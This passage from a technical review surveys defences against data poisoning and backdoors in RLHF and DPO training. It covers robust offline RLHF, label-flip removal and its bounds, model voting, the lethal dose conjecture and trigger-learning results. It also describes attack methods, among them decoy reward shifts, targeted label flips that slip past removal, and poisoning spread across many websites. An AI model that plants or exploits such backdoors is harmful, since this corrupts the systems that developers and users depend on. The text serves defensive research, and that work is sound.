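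An attacker can also use a decoy. If there is a third action that truly earns 0.3, the smallest attack would leave its reward unchanged. The attacker instead raises that reward to 0.45, exactly 0.1 below the preferred action's 0.55, and lowers the best action's reward to 0.30. The learner treats only the decoy as suspect and splits its choices between the decoy and the attacker's preferred action. It earns 0.2, although the theorem would guarantee at least 0.5. The total change to the rewards is about 20% larger than in the smallest attack.

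Even random noise added after the attack weakens the defence, because the noise hides the exact gaps. Banihashem and colleagues do not study attackers who plan around the defence, leaving that to future work.

### Allowing any change to a limited share of the data

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) makes no assumption about the attacker's goal. The attacker can inspect the whole preference dataset and change the responses and labels in any pairs, up to a share ε of the total.

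The learner looks for the reward weights and the fraction 1 − ε of the pairs that fit each other best, and ignores the remaining pairs. It alternates between fitting the weights and choosing which pairs to keep. More general versions of the method then collect all reward functions that explain the data nearly as well and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

The guarantee limits how far this policy falls short of a good one, and the limit depends on how well the honest data cover the relevant features. If the data cover every direction in feature space, the limit grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under two weaker conditions, which mainly concern the directions that the good policy uses, it grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε. For ε = 1%, these three factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32.

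These guarantees are weak for realistic numbers of features. The first requires every direction to have coverage of at least 5ε. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the squared difference between two responses is at most 4, and this total is split among all directions. With 384 features, the least covered direction gets at most 4/384, or about 1%, so the guarantee can apply only when ε is below about 0.2%. The √ε guarantee includes a factor of d^1.5 for d features. With 384 features, one-step decisions and all other constants set to 1, its bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall once about 0.003% of the pairs are false, which is four pairs in 160,000.

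The fourth-root version also needs on the order of d⁵/ε³ runs of a robust reinforcement learning method, or about 100 billion runs for 10 features and ε = 1%. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, not tests on language models.

The guarantees also do not rule out backdoors, because they concern average performance on the honest distribution of situations. A trigger that never occurs in that distribution does not affect the average.

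Deciding which data to ignore is itself a hard problem. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to remove 20 examples from 1,000. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* proves that finding the subset with the widest margin is NP-complete even for a very simple classifier, the one-class support vector machine. The proof converts a logic puzzle into data points, so that the puzzle has a solution exactly when some subset reaches a certain margin. NP-completeness concerns the worst datasets, and a shortcut may work well on others. Mandal and colleagues prove that their first guarantee holds even if the alternating search does not find the best subset, provided that coverage is good enough.

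### Removing the labels that could do the most damage

In their October 2026 paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can flip at most K labels. For a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by the same magnitude whichever response was labelled as preferred, so a developer can rank all pairs by potential damage without knowing which labels are false. One defence removes the top K pairs, and another gives them less weight. Either can include a penalty that keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

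The table gives results for these defences in the tests where the random-noise correction did badly, with 30% of the labels flipped. The figures again show divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels.

| Method | Random flips | Most influential pairs | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
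| Removal with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Lower weights | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Lower weights with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Removal works very well when the attacker flips the most influential pairs, because it deletes every false label. Against the attack aimed at a target policy, removal alone is worse than no defence. That attack chooses pairs mainly by the direction of their shifts. Only 42% of its flips were among the removed pairs, so false labels still made up 25% of the remaining data.

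The penalty provides most of the protection against the targeted attack, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Removal then lowers it to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO still did slightly better in the same test.

With clean labels, the penalty alone causes a divergence of 0.069. In smaller tests on three datasets, when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, every method with the penalty ended further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. At 20% and 30%, they all ended closer. The penalty therefore helps most against attackers who control far more labels than one annotator would normally supply.

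Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every set of K flips, including flips by an attacker who knows the defence. If S is the sum of the K largest possible shifts, δ is the largest shift among the pairs that remain and N is the number of pairs, removal keeps the gradient within

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

of its clean value. But K flips can move the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, which is never larger. This bound therefore does not show that removal helps. A sharper version could, but it depends on how much the removed honest pairs would have contributed, which a developer cannot calculate without clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods.

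### Ruling out an attack with K flips

For some target policies, a calculation can prove that no set of K flips is enough. The simplest version divides the gradient that the attacker must cancel by the largest possible shift. In their earlier paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues give two further tests. Let g be that gradient and ε the length of the leftover gradient that the attacker can accept. No attack with K flips exists if

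‖g‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix V that contains all the shifts. It is the longest total shift that weights with a combined length of 1 can produce, and K flips correspond to weights of length √K.

The other test uses the length B of the largest shift and the highest correlation μ between any two shifts. It rules out an attack if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

The right-hand side comes from squaring a sum of K vectors, which gives the squared length of each vector plus K(K − 1) cross terms. If the shifts point in different directions, they reinforce one another less, and the attacker needs more of them.

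In the earlier example with a gradient of length 10 and β = 0.1, the simple bound rules out attacks with up to 49 flips. The second test rules out attacks with up to 55 flips at a correlation of 0.81 and up to 96 at 0.26, the highest correlations in the paper's two subsets of real preference data. A large dataset probably contains some nearly identical pairs, which push μ towards 1 and remove the second test's advantage.

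Failing both tests does not mean an attack exists. Passing one protects only against the target policy used in the calculation, so an attacker could aim for another harmful policy that is easier to reach. The developer also needs the honest labels to calculate g, so the test is more useful for assessing a trusted dataset before attackers can access it than for clearing a suspicious one.

### Training many models and letting them vote

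Some guarantees also hold for neural networks. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of several groups. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every answer. An added example can influence only the model trained on its group.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15. If the attacker flips nine of the majority's votes, the result is still 26 to 24, but flipping ten produces a tie. The answer therefore withstands nine poisoned examples, or ten if the rule for ties favours the original answer. This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, even for prompts with a secret trigger.

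But pretraining attacks have succeeded with 250 documents, and 50 models can never guarantee an answer against that many. A guarantee would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the 260 billion tokens that trained the largest model in those experiments would give each of the 501 about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, while the original had 13 billion. If only 70% of the models agree, the developer needs 1,251 of them, with about 10 million parameters each.

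A guarantee against ten poisoned documents adds little where an attack needs more than 100. It would help more against the few false demonstrations that can disable a robot arm, but splitting 320 demonstrations among 50 models would leave each with about six. Voting is also harder with free text, because two models rarely write the same answer. They would have to vote on each successive token or on a simple choice such as whether to refuse.

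Voting is more practical if the developer groups data by contributor instead of by example. A malicious annotator could then corrupt only one model, however many false labels they supplied. With InstructGPT's 40 contractors and 33,000 comparison prompts, each model would train on about 825 prompts.

### How much poison any defence can tolerate

In 2022, Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a general limit on defences, the lethal dose conjecture. If even the best learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then no defence for a dataset of N examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. They proved this for several simple problems, including memorising labels and separating two overlapping clouds of points, but not in general.

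The reason is easiest to see for memorisation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 preference pairs concern one topic and all favour answer A. An attacker adds 20 similar pairs that favour B. The same 40 pairs could have arisen if B were correct and the attacker had added the 20 pairs for A. A defence that uses only the data must respond the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. A learner needs about 50 random pairs to expect to see the topic once, so N/n is 1,000/50 = 20, the number of pairs the attacker added.

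If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence when each model learns from as few examples as possible. The limit also grows with the dataset if n stays the same, whereas the number of documents needed to attack a single language model hardly grew when the dataset became 20 times larger. Large datasets might therefore allow much better protection than ordinary training provides. However, larger models also learn rarer facts and skills, which have a larger n.

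The limit applies to defences that use only the data. If the developer has verified one of the 40 pairs, or knows that 20 of them came from the same new account, the two cases no longer look alike.

### Learning the trigger the way the model did

Examples of the trigger can also give the defender an advantage. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a trigger condition enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, it cannot work like a digital signature, which would let the attacker produce any number of triggers while nobody else could work out the condition.

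To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs a training procedure that turns labelled examples into a model that reacts to triggers and ignores other inputs. Such a model is a classifier for triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate classifier. If the trigger condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can influence the model's weights only through the labels. If the key instead arrived with the prompt, a defender who can inspect all inputs would see it.

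Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's 85% to 93%. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples under this rule, but neither their models nor the defender's did better than chance on new lists.

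In a second experiment, the backdoor activated only when a prompt contained every one of up to ten secret strings. The defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. The sample sizes roughly tripled at each step, and the two never differed by more than one step. Three published backdoors that rely on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics gave similar results. For the style-based one, the attacker's accuracy was 79% and the defender's 80%.

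The main gap is how the defender gets the examples. Ordinary user logs may contain no triggers, and the theorem does not help to find them. Kaneko also used an existing method that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers, then labelled the results by watching how the model responded. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels, but most runs with ten strings failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also already knew the attacker's fixed response, and the search looked for inputs that produced it. A developer who does not know the hidden behaviour would have a harder task.

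A defender who has clean and triggered versions of the same inputs can also repair a reward model without retraining it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) compares the model's internal features on the two versions, then suppresses the features that the trigger activates.

Kaneko's theorem does not cover an attacker who edits weights directly, tampers with the randomness of training or designs the training inputs around the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) and Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographically protected backdoors using the first two methods. The theorem is therefore no reason to trust a checkpoint from an untrusted source.

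### Changing where the feedback comes from

Reinforcement learning that scores answers with fixed rules leaves no annotator to corrupt, but it protects only one stage of training. In the experiments on terminal agents, backdoors from pretraining survived it. An attacker can also supply tasks with wrong official answers, as in the benchmark attacks.

Fixed rules handle matters of judgement poorly. For these, developers could limit each annotator's influence by combining their views with a method such as the median. Suppose a developer estimates a reward weight separately from each of 40 annotators' data. For a promotional feature, 39 of the estimates are −1, and the estimate from one malicious annotator is 79. The average is +1, so one person has reversed the result, but the median is still −1. If only one annotator's data contains a secret trigger, the other 39 estimates of the trigger's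 weight are zero, so the median is also zero.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025) studies a related method. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper finds that standard RLHF is not strategyproof, and that a single strategic annotator can cause substantial harm. It also proves that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy. The paper's median-based method is only approximately strategyproof, and its guarantees again depend on good coverage.

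A strategyproof method stops annotators from gaining more influence by exaggerating their preferences, but a malicious annotator who wants a harmful policy can still vote for it honestly. The method also fails if one person controls most of the accounts.

Both medians and voting by contributor therefore depend on data provenance, a reliable record of who supplied each example and whether anyone has changed it since. Such records let a developer limit each contributor's share of the data and remove a contributor's data after discovering an attack, although they do not show which examples are false. After removing data, the developer may still have to retrain the model to undo what it learned from them. Provenance is most useful for hired annotators, whose identities a developer can check, and least useful for web text, where an attacker can spread 250 documents over 250 sites that appear unrelated.
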